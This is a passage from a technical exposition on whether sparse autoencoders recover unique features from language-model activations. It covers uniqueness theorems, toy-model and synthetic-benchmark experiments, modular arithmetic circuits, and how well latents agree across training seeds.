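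The same reasoning works when activations mix several directions. For example, activations might be scattered over the floor and two adjoining walls of a room, with each one mixing two of three directions. Even if no activation lies exactly along an edge, the edges are determined because they are where the surfaces meet. Any three directions that can describe every activation using only two at a time must run along those edges.

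Mathematicians proved general versions of this result before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They usually assume the spark condition, under which no vector has two different sparse descriptions in the true dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011) showed in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the data then determine the dictionary if they include enough varied examples of every combination of entries. Any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the data equally sparsely must have the same entries, apart from their order and scale. An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein required the other dictionary to satisfy the spark condition too.

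Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data, where the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise. For *m* directions used *k* at a time, they showed that this many examples can be enough:

N = m(k − 1) × (number of ways to choose k directions from m) + m

*N* is 96 for six directions used two at a time, and about 4 × 10²⁰ for 512 directions used eight at a time. By comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations. Fewer examples may work in practice, but nobody can collect enough activations from a language model to satisfy this version of the theorem.

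### The postulate and the first theorem

These results compare dictionaries whose size and sparsity are known or at least bounded. For a language model, nobody knows the right values. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, therefore asked what happens when both can vary. They start from a postulate, a precise version of the hypothesis that models represent properties of their inputs as directions:

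f(x) = Az(x)

Here *f*(*x*) is the activation for an input *x*, and the columns of *A* are *M* directions of length one. The list *z*(*x*) gives the strength of each direction for that input. The strengths are never negative, and at most *K* of them are above zero. Peng and colleagues call the entries of *z* atomic features and the columns of *A* atomic directions. The features are properties of the input, and the directions are the units inside the model that represent them. Below, an atom is an atomic feature together with its direction.

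The postulate also requires that ‖*Av*‖ ≥ *γ*‖*v*‖ for some fixed positive *γ* and every list *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries. Two descriptions with *K* non-zero entries each can differ in at most 2*K* places, so under this condition two different descriptions cannot produce the same activation. The activation therefore determines the strengths, though a simple linear readout may not recover them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, treats linear representation and linear readout as separate hypotheses.

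The dictionary size is *M*, and the description length *K* is the largest number of atoms that any input needs. Richness requires that every combination of *K* atoms occurs among the inputs, and that the strengths within each combination vary so freely that no finite set of fixed relationships, such as "these two are always equally strong", covers all the cases. When *K* is two or more, no finite set of texts can be rich, because finitely many activations always lie on finitely many lines. Richness is therefore an idealisation about all possible inputs.

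Peng and colleagues compare the atomic dictionary with rivals, and they call a rival efficient if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- it has the same size and the same description length as the atomic dictionary;
- it has a shorter description length, whatever its size;
- it is smaller, and its description length is less than twice as long.

By their Theorem 1, if the inputs are rich, any efficient dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly is the atomic dictionary, possibly with its entries reordered. No other exact dictionary can shorten the descriptions, however many entries it has. An exact dictionary with fewer entries than the atomic one must use at least 2*K* of them for some input.

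Three lines in a plane, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), show that this doubling can happen. A dictionary with all three directions needs one entry per activation. Without (1, 1), the other two still describe everything, but activations on the third line need both. In high dimensions, the price of a smaller dictionary is usually much greater. For almost every choice of atomic directions in *d* dimensions, Peng and colleagues proved that a dictionary with *M*′ entries, where *M*′ is greater than *d*, has a description length of at least

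1 + (d − 1)(M − M′) / M

If an activation has 3,072 numbers, as in one of the models studied, a dictionary with 10 per cent fewer entries would need more than 300 of its entries for some input.

Theorem 1 also implies that at most one dictionary can satisfy both the postulate and richness. If two did, the one with the shorter descriptions would be an efficient rival to the other and so would have to be identical to it. If their descriptions were equally long, the same argument would apply to the smaller dictionary.

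The theorem does not rule out dictionaries that are at least as large as the atomic one and use more entries per input. The framework includes a preference for short descriptions, much as van Kolck uses a preference for simple interactions to decide whether a particle is elementary.

### How the proof works

Suppose a rival dictionary with description length *K*′ reproduces every activation. Choose any *K* atoms and consider their span, the set of all vectors that can be built from them. The rival has only finitely many groups of *K*′ entries, and each activation made from the chosen atoms lies in the span of one of these groups. If no group's span contained the atoms' whole span, these activations would all lie in finitely many smaller flat pieces of it, which richness rules out. So the span of a single group must contain the span of the atoms. Since *K*′ entries span at most *K*′ dimensions,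 *K*′ must be at least *K*.

If the two dictionaries have the same size and description length, the argument about the room applies. Two groups of atoms that share exactly one atom span spaces that meet in a line. The spaces spanned by the corresponding groups in the rival dictionary must meet in the same line, which is possible only if those groups share an entry that points along it. Repeating this for every atom shows that the dictionaries are the same.

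The harder case is a smaller dictionary with *K*′ below 2*K*. Peng and colleagues link each atom to the rival entries needed to build it. If every atom can be paired with a different linked entry, the rival must have at least *M* entries. Hall's marriage theorem guarantees such a pairing if every set of atoms is linked to at least as many entries as it has members. Sets of up to 2*K* atoms meet this condition, because *n* independent directions cannot be built from fewer than *n* entries.

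If a larger set fails, there is a smallest one that does. We can join its atoms into a tree in which each branch stands for a different rival entry linked to the atoms at both ends. This tree contains a smaller tree with 2*K* + 1 atoms and 2*K* branches, whose atoms we can colour black and white so that every branch joins a black atom to a white one. One colour has at most *K* atoms, and those atoms touch all the branches, so they are linked to at least 2*K* rival entries. But a single group of *K*′ entries covers any *K* atoms, and *K*′ is less than 2*K*. This is a contradiction, so no set can fail and the rival cannot be smaller.

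Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, used AI to prove the final versions, and published computer-checked proofs in the language Lean.

### Coloured shapes again

In the coloured shapes example from Leask and colleagues, an SAE can represent each input with two of six latents (three colours and three shapes) or with one of nine latents that each combine a colour and a shape. Suppose the network really has six directions, all at right angles.

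If every colour and shape always has strength 1, all blue squares produce the same activation, the sum of the blue and square directions. There are only nine possible activations, and the nine-latent dictionary reproduces them exactly. It also satisfies richness, which at a description length of one only requires each entry to occur on its own. The six-latent dictionary does not satisfy richness, because its strengths never vary. By the standard of Theorem 1, the atoms are therefore the nine combinations, even though the network was built from six directions. The theorem permits the six-latent dictionary as a rival, since it is smaller and its descriptions are exactly twice as long.

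The activations do contain evidence of the six directions, since the step from a blue circle to a blue square is the same as the step from a red circle to a red square. The theorem doesn't use this regularity, because it compares dictionaries only by their size and the length of their descriptions.

The nine-latent dictionary can no longer describe every activation exactly once colours and shapes vary in strength independently. Suppose a pale blue square has strength 1 for blue and 3 for square. The "blue square" latent points along the diagonal between those two directions, so the closest it can get to (1, 3) is (2, 2), a squared error of 2. Adding other latents cannot make the description exact, because any sum of combined latents contains equal amounts of colour and shape, and this activation has three times as much shape as colour. The six-latent dictionary describes it exactly with two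 latents, blue and square.

Theorem 1 still does not apply to the six directions, because richness requires every pair to occur and nothing is both blue and red. Garfinkle and Hillar give a weaker condition that covers this case. For each direction, the combinations that include it must have nothing else in common. Blue, for example, occurs with circle, square and triangle, and these three combinations share only blue. If the analyst looks for six entries and uses at most two per input, then by their theorem 144 activations would be enough to determine the six directions, with 16 different ratios of colour strength to shape strength for each of the nine combinations.

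The guarantee weakens quickly if the analyst allows too many entries. With enough data, a dictionary of seven entries is certain to contain at least four of the six directions, and a dictionary of eight at least two. With nine entries, the theorem no longer guarantees any.

A dictionary of eight entries could, for example, replace "blue" with three entries, each blue minus half of one shape. The description of a blue square would then combine "blue minus half a square" with a stronger "square" to compensate. It would still be exact and use two entries, but no single entry would be active for everything blue. The condition on *γ* in Peng and colleagues' theory excludes this dictionary because four of its entries lie in a three-dimensional space. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce that condition.

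### Features that never occur alone

Some features, meaning properties of the input, occur only when another does. For example, if the model treats all dogs as pets, every text about dogs is also about pets. Suppose the parent feature, "pet", has direction (1, 0) and the child, "dog", has direction (0, 1). An activation of (2, 1) can be written as 2(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) or as 2.5(1, 0) + 1(−0.5, 1). In both descriptions the parent and the child are active and the child has strength 1, but the direction for "dog" is (0, 1) in the first and (−0.5, 1) in the second.

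Peng and colleagues give the general rule. Let *p* and *c* be the strengths of the parent and the child, and let **p** and **c** be their directions. For any *λ* that is zero or more,

p**p** + c**c** = (p + λc)**p** + c(**c** − λ**p**)

The example uses *λ* = 0.5. Activations cannot determine *λ*, because the child never occurs without the parent, whose strength absorbs the change. The same features are active on the same inputs in both descriptions, but the angle between the two directions is 90 degrees in the first and about 117 in the second. A claim about the angle between a model's "dog" and "pet" directions therefore depends on the description, unlike a claim about which texts activate each feature. As with Coleman's two theories, an exact formula translates one description into the other.

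Negative values of *λ* would mix some of the parent's direction into the child's. With *λ* = −1, the child's direction becomes (1, 1), and an activation of (1, 1) can be represented without the parent. Peng and colleagues mention this as a possible source of feature absorption, in which a latent for a broad property fails to activate on some inputs that have it. Their theory excludes this mixing by allowing the child to be stronger than the parent. With *λ* = −1, an activation of (1, 2) would require a parent strength of −1, which would violate the postulate.

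If two features always occur together, the activations determine even less. When the features' strengths vary independently, the activations fill part of a plane, and the problem is the same as with (3, 1). Ruling out negative strengths eliminates some pairs of directions but leaves infinitely many. If the strengths instead keep a fixed ratio, all the activations lie on one line, and a single entry describes them perfectly. Zhao concludes that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. Texts in which the two features occur separately could resolve the ambiguity, so it sometimes comes from the researcher's choice of texts rather than from the network.

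### Dictionaries that are too small

Theorem 1 applies to dictionaries that reproduce every activation exactly, which no SAE does on a language model. Peng and colleagues' Theorem 2, the recovery principle, applies to dictionaries that have fewer entries than there are atoms and only approximate the activations. According to this theorem, a good enough dictionary closely matches the most common atoms, and a larger one matches more atoms.

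A small dictionary may do better with separate parts than with compounds tailored to its training texts. Peng and colleagues compare the problem to inventing a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by coining "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need another word to cancel the sidewalk, so they would do better with "tree" and "sidewalk".

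The theorem has a condition on how common an atom is. Let *p*ᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these fractions for all atoms outside the *m* most common. A dictionary with *m* entries is guaranteed to recover atom *i* if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on *m* or *M*. Recovery means that some entry points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common atom is proportional to 1/*i*², the tail *T*(*m*) is roughly proportional to 1/*m*, and the theorem covers about the first √(*m*/*C*) atoms. Even if *C* were only 1, a dictionary of 10,000 entries would be certain to contain just 100 atoms.

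The real constant is far larger, with the published proof giving a *C* above 10¹⁹⁰ for *K* = 8, so the guarantee would apply only if the atoms left out of the dictionary almost never occurred. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is weak, and in their simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the bound guarantees. The theorem is still useful because it implies that the common atoms should persist as the dictionary grows. The researchers tested this prediction on two models that turn texts into vectors.

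The theorem also assumes that whenever one atom is active, each of the others is absent with at least some fixed probability. Parents and children break this rule, so Peng and colleagues proved a separate version for them. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary identifies when the parent and each child are active, but not their exact directions, because of the freedom to choose *λ*.

Finally, the dictionary has to use the right sparsity. Theorem 2 assumes that it can use exactly as many entries per input as there are active atoms, but nobody knows that number for a real model. Suppose a model represents a dog as "pet" plus "dog" and a cat as "pet" plus "cat". An SAE that may use only one entry per input will tend to learn a "pet dog" entry and a "pet cat" entry, even if it has room for more. No entry then represents "pet" alone, although both contain its direction. With two entries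 per input and room for three, the SAE can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. This improves reconstruction only if their strengths vary, because otherwise the two compound entries already reconstruct the inputs exactly. Peng and colleagues call such compounds molecules, and suggest that feature splitting often results from allowing too few entries in the dictionary or for each input.

They liken training larger SAEs to building larger particle accelerators in the hope of revealing more of the fundamental particles. The comparison is imperfect because a larger dictionary, under the recovery principle, adds new atoms while keeping the common ones from the smaller dictionary. When physicists probed protons and neutrons at higher energies, they replaced them with quarks in the list of elementary particles. If the postulate is right, the list of features depends much less on dictionary size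 than the list of elementary particles depends on energy.

### Testing the postulate

The theorems show that a decomposition is unique if the postulate and the other conditions hold, but they give no reason to believe that a language model satisfies them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that if Theorem 1 seems too strong to be true of real models, a sceptic could take that as a reason to reject the postulate.

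Some simple shapes violate it. Suppose the activations form a circle centred on the origin, so that every activation *v* has an opposite, −*v*. Adding the descriptions of the two would give a combination of at most 2*K* entries, all with positive strengths, that equals zero, which the condition on *γ* forbids. An SAE will still return a dictionary for such a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on one. Each latent covered an arc whose boundaries correspond to nothing in the circle itself, and dividing the circle into more arcs slightly reduced the loss.

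Models sometimes arrange related inputs, such as the days of the year, roughly in a circle. Peng and colleagues reply that such a pattern can come from ordinary features whose strengths rise and fall together. They reproduced one for dates using only twelve latents related to months. A circle in the activations therefore refutes the postulate only if it passes through opposite points, as the idealised one does.

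Disagreement between SAEs would not refute it either, because an SAE may fail to find a unique dictionary even if one exists. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, report a proof that the usual encoder, which computes all the strengths in one simple step, cannot recover sparse descriptions as well as the best methods can. They suggest that this weakness, along with imperfect training, might explain why SAEs do not always find the same features. The activations probably have enough dimensions. When the dictionary is known, the number of dimensions needed to recover the strengths grows in proportion to *K* log(*M*/*K*), where *M* is the number of features and *K* is the number active at a time. For a million features with 32 active, this is about 330, before multiplying by a constant, and large language models have thousands of dimensions.

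Even if the postulate is true, it describes only the activations. Like the SAE's loss, the theorems don't depend on what later layers do with the activations, so two networks with identical activations at one layer would have the same atoms there even if their later layers used those activations differently.

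## Experiments on small networks with known workings

Since nobody knows whether language models meet the conditions of Peng and colleagues' theorems, researchers also study cases where they know the answer. In one design, they choose some directions, generate artificial activations by adding up a few directions at a time, and check whether a method can recover the directions from the activations alone. In another, they train a tiny network on a task they can analyse completely. Such networks are also useful for testing ways of splitting up the weights and for exhaustive searches for circuits.

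*Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes an early experiment, led by Lee Sharkey, in which researchers trained an SAE on sparse sums of random directions. With a suitable dictionary size and sparsity penalty, these planted directions had, on average, a very close match among the latents. But the researchers could recognise suitable settings only by comparing the latents with the planted directions, which is impossible on a language model. So they looked for indirect signs of success, with mixed results on real models.

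### Combinations in place of planted features

Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether the sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn combinations of features, as in the coloured-shapes example. They planted four features in two pairs, so that each input contained either x₁ or x₂ and, independently, either y₁ or y₂, much as a shape has one colour and one outline. A tiny network learned to compress these inputs into two numbers, storing x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along another. They then trained SAEs on the compressed activations. When the features' strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, the SAEs almost always learned the four diagonal directions, one for each combination of an x and a y.

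As with the "blue square" latent, the sparsity penalty explains this result. Suppose x₁ has strength *a* and y₁ has strength *b*. Latents along the planted axes describe the activation exactly, with strengths that total *a* + *b*. Latents along the diagonals also do so, with strengths of (*a* + *b*)/√2 and |*a* − *b*|/√2, which total √2 times the larger of *a* and *b*. Averaged over all inputs, the total is 1 for the axes and about 0.94 for the diagonals.

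It is debatable whether the SAEs made a mistake. One reader argued that other directions could have generated the same activations, and that an SAE has no information about which ones the experimenters had in mind. Another pointed out that in a simpler version, where the two strengths were always equal, every activation lay on a diagonal. Anders accepted that the true features of that dataset were "not the ones that I wanted them to be". Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem would not have favoured the planted axes either, because their condition on *γ* rules out dictionaries with opposite directions.

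The researchers also tried a set of inputs in which 75 per cent contained only one feature. By the same arithmetic, the average total is about 0.63 for the planted axes and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the penalty favours the planted features. The SAEs found them more often, but still not reliably. The remaining failures probably came from the training rather than the penalty.

### Too few latents per input

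An SAE can also mix planted features because the average number of latents active per input, called L0, is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, whereas researchers have usually treated it as a free choice between sparser and more accurate descriptions.

The researchers began with five planted features whose directions were at right angles. On average, two features were active at a time, and the first tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions perfectly. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those four latents picked up a negative amount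 of its direction.

Mixing helps because the SAE no longer has enough latents to describe every feature separately. If feature A usually accompanies feature B, adding a little of A's direction to B's latent reduces the average error. The researchers expect the same in language models, where a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

In a larger test they planted 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with three values of L0.

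| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features |
| 11 | The SAE recovered all the planted features |
| 18 | Many latents were correct, but others mixed features |

At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the planted directions and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it. SAEs that began at an L0 of 2 and moved up to the correct value of 11 kept many wrong latents, while those that began at 20 and moved down to 11 recovered the planted features.

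Since nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, the researchers tried to infer it from the directions of the latents. If latents mix the same features, their directions should be similar. In the 50-feature test, the average similarity between latents was indeed lowest at an L0 of 11. In SAEs trained on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the latents also worked best as classifiers around that value. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one, because on one of the models the similarity stayed near its minimum over a wide range. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. If so, no single L0 would suit them all.

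### A benchmark with 16,384 planted features

These tests used few features, arranged simply. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a harder test by planting 16,384 features as directions in a 768-dimensional space. They arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, where a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Some features are common and others rare, and about 34 are active at a time. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they assume that SAEs trained on language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

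They compared five designs. The Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct the activations from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole, did best. They scored each latent from 0 to 1 on how well it detected its closest planted feature, where a high score requires few misses and few false alarms. The best Matryoshka SAEs reached 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the right answers averaged 0.97, so the information was present in the activations.

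Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether an SAE had recovered the planted features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever the previous ones left unexplained, reconstructed activations most accurately but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the reconstructions improved and the recovery got worse. With more overlap, a flexible method has more ways to build an activation out of the wrong directions.

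Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the hypothesis that models represent features as directions, because their data satisfies that hypothesis by design. The benchmark shows that poor results from an SAE are weak evidence against the hypothesis. But it is no evidence that the hypothesis holds for language models, where poor results could come from flaws in both.

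In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to design better SAEs for the benchmark. With occasional hints, Claude raised the detection score from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the classifiers. The average similarity between latents and planted directions rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84. Even when Chanin supplied the correct strengths of 4,096 features and trained only the directions, the similarity reached only 0.87. The dictionary leaves out three-quarters of the planted features, and a latent can reduce the error by shifting its direction towards missing features that often occur with its own. An SAE can therefore detect almost exactly when a feature is active but still get its direction somewhat wrong.

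Claude could make this progress because the benchmark compared each attempt with the planted features. Chanin suspects that some of the gains are specific to this dataset. He could not confirm the gains on language models, where one of the changes seemed to break the SAEs.

### Checking the scores used on language models

Researchers studying language models have to judge SAEs by indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used planted features to check some of these scores. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender when it is supposed to identify a profession. The test removes the latents most associated with the cue and measures how much less the classifier relies on it. When the test removed many latents, SAEs that had recovered the planted features better tended to score worse.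 On a real language model, this score and a related one, Targeted Probe Perturbation, could fall as an SAE was trained for longer.

The most reliable score measured how well a few latents could classify texts in 113 datasets, but it still did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design. Another common score measures how well a written label predicts when a latent is active. It could not be checked this way because the planted features have no meaning for a label to describe.

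### Who decides what was planted

The experimenter decides which planted features are basic, and the activations are sometimes consistent with a different choice. Peng and colleagues' formula for "pet" and "dog" also applies to the feature hierarchies in SynthSAEBench, so someone could choose a different direction for each of the 10,752 planted features that have a parent and still generate exactly the same activations. This would change the score for an SAE's directions, even though the SAE and the data stayed the same. The detection score is less sensitive to the experimenter's choice, because the SAE's latents would still be active on the same inputs.

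Experimenters also have to guess how closely their synthetic data resemble a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge they don't know how many features to plant, how much the features should overlap, or how often they should occur together. Real networks may also contain structures that nobody has thought to include in the synthetic data.

### Modular addition

In a small trained network, the features come from training. The best-known example is a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turns addition into rotation around a circle.

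The network first represents each number *a* by cos *ka* and sin *ka*, which give a position on a circle, for a few values of *k*, called frequencies. For inputs *a* and *b*, it then computes cos *k*(*a* + *b*) and sin *k*(*a* + *b*), which give the position of the sum. Finally, it scores each answer *c* by adding up cos *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) over the frequencies. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, while for wrong answers the terms partly cancel. The researchers checked this account by comparing it with the weights and activations, and by removing particular frequencies and observing the effect.

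They did not explain how the middle layer computes the position of the sum. A standard formula does it by multiplication:

cos k(a + b) = cos ka × cos kb − sin ka × sin kb

But the ReLU neurons in that layer cannot multiply two inputs directly. The researchers tried every possible input and found that multiplication explained the layer's output well, but they did not explain how the neurons did it. One of them later guessed that the neurons approximate two quadratic functions, (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4, whose difference is *xy*.

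A third account came from Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They found that the layer approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos k(a + b − c)

The integral runs over a full circle of angles *φ*. Each neuron has its own angle and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so hundreds of neurons together closely approximate the integral. The account predicts that the angle in a neuron's output weights should be twice the angle in its input weights, and the researchers found this almost exactly. In their main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They also proved from the weights alone, without trying every input, that the error was at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. This bound is loose, but the earlier accounts had none. When they trained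 151 networks from different random starts, the neurons' input and output frequencies matched completely in 100 of them, and in most of those the integral was a good approximation.

This account also needed a correction. It implies that the network's scores should shrink by a factor of |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| for some pairs of inputs. But a formula with this factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in the scores, while a simpler formula without it explained 98 per cent. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons. It is twice the main frequency and compensates where the factor is close to zero.

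The networks in this study also differed slightly from the original. They used a clock with 59 hours, and their attention was fixed to average the two inputs before the middle layer. In these networks, the layer doubles a frequency instead of multiplying two separate inputs. The integral is therefore a well-supported account of these networks, but the original may work differently in detail.

The sines and cosines in the embedding, the network's first step, stayed in place through all these changes. The description of the middle layer as multiplication also remained correct about what the original layer computes, because the researchers had checked every input. It did not cover how individual neurons do the multiplication, much as the theory of pions and nucleons does not describe quarks. The guess about quadratic functions concerned the neurons, so it could be wrong without affecting the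 description of the layer.

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) note that changing the training settings can produce different circuits, and that some simple networks use many more frequencies than transformers do. They propose a more abstract algorithm that covers all the known solutions. Two networks can thus have different parts but implement the same algorithm at a more abstract level.

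### Finding the right order for multiplication

Networks trained to multiply on a 113-hour clock show how much a decomposition can depend on the researcher's choice of description. Earlier studies reported that these networks use all the frequencies, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found a simple pattern after listing the numbers in a different order.

The new order comes from the powers of 3. On this clock, they pass through every number from 1 to 112 before repeating, so each number can be labelled by its exponent. Multiplying two numbers means adding their labels, as in 3² × 3³ = 3⁵. When Nguyen arranged the numbers by label, four frequencies stood out in the embedding, and 496 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer responded mainly to a single frequency. In the ordinary order, no frequency stood out and no neuron responded mainly to one. The network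 appears to turn multiplication into addition and then use the same rotations as before.

Both orders describe the same weights without losing anything, so neither is false. But only one gives a short description, and that order also matches the structure of the task.

Part of Nguyen's description is still a convention, because it labels the numbers by powers of 3. The powers of 27 also pass through all 112 numbers, and labels based on 27 would move the peaks from frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 to 6, 24, 29 and 56. Like the choice of Greenwich for longitude, the choice of 3 affects the numbers on the peaks, but not how many peaks there are or which neurons share one.

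Nguyen knew which order to try because mathematicians already understood multiplication on a clock. Nobody has a comparable theory of the tasks that a language model performs. A researcher who finds no simple pattern in a language model therefore cannot easily tell whether there is none or whether it would show up under a different description.

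## Repeating a decomposition with other seeds, sizes and data

Because a language model has no list of planted features to check a dictionary against, researchers can instead retrain the SAE and see which latents reappear. If they change only the random seed, any difference between the two dictionaries comes from the method, since the model and the training texts are the same. A direction that appears in many runs is a better candidate for a part of the model than one that appears only once.

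Dictionary size and training texts limit what an SAE can learn more directly than the seed does, so changing either should change the features to some extent. A dictionary with 100,000 entries has room for features that one with 1,000 has to leave out, and an SAE trained on no texts about chemistry cannot learn a latent for chemistry. The important question is whether two dictionaries share the features that both have room for and that appear in both sets of training texts.

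### Pairing up the latents

The latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so before comparing two dictionaries, researchers have to match latents in one with latents in the other. They usually measure how alike two latents' directions are by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Many studies count two latents as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

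In hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles, so this rule is much stricter than it would be in two. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by rotating one dictionary at random while keeping the angles between its own entries, and found that no pair of latents then reached 0.7.

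The rule can still pair latents that stand for different things. In the coloured shapes example, a "blue square" latent lies halfway between "blue" and "square", so its similarity to each is about 0.71, just enough to count as a match for either. Lim and colleagues looked for such false matches in SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, a small language model, by comparing when the latents were active. Matched latents were usually active on nearly the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidate.

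The strictest common test comes from Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They pair the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximise total similarity, once using the encoder weights, which determine when each latent is active, and once using the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. A simpler rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents have the same neighbour. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that one-to-one pairing and nearest neighbours matched almost the same latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity, the share of latents above 0.7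 and the share that pass the strict test.

The threshold usually matters more than the pairing rule. Paulo and Belrose's pairs fell into a high-similarity group and a low-similarity group, so there was some reason to set the threshold between them. Other comparisons have many pairs with intermediate similarity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE trained on 500 million activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B with SAEs trained on fewer. With 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 67 per cent of latents, but only 2 per cent also reached the similarity threshold of 0.7. With 50 million, the figures were 83 and 29 per cent.

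Agreement on a partner seems too lenient a test, because in one example from another of their SAEs, a latent for medical topics had a partner that responded to mathematics and code. The SAE trained on 5 million activations also preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference SAE did, so latents can still change with more data even when reconstruction is already good. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge on the same dictionary as the data grow, but they had to assume that training finds the best dictionary and that there is only one.

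### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the two SAEs had about 131,000 latents each and shared only 30 per cent of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one of the nine, and the trend suggested that some would have no counterpart however many seeds were added.

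Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local minima of the SAE's loss. A local minimum is a dictionary that no small change can improve, though a better one may exist. Different seeds can lead to different minima even if there is a unique best dictionary. They recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

Agreement between seeds depends heavily on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained many SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The table compares three types that use a similar number of latents per input. TopK SAEs keep only the *k* largest strengths, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate cutoff for each latent.

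| Type of SAE | Latents active per input | Variation explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

All three types describe the same activations, so the share of stable latents does not measure the share of GPT-2's features that are real. The most stable type also reconstructs the activations least accurately.

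Agreement between runs also depends on other settings. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement with larger dictionaries and with more active latents per input, and more agreement with longer training. When Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, 64 per cent of latents had a match in both of two other runs when 64 were active at a time, 56 per cent when 128 were, and only 3 per cent when 256 were. Most latents in the last group were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable. Longer training does not remove the instability entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion activations, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

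### Latents that do not come back

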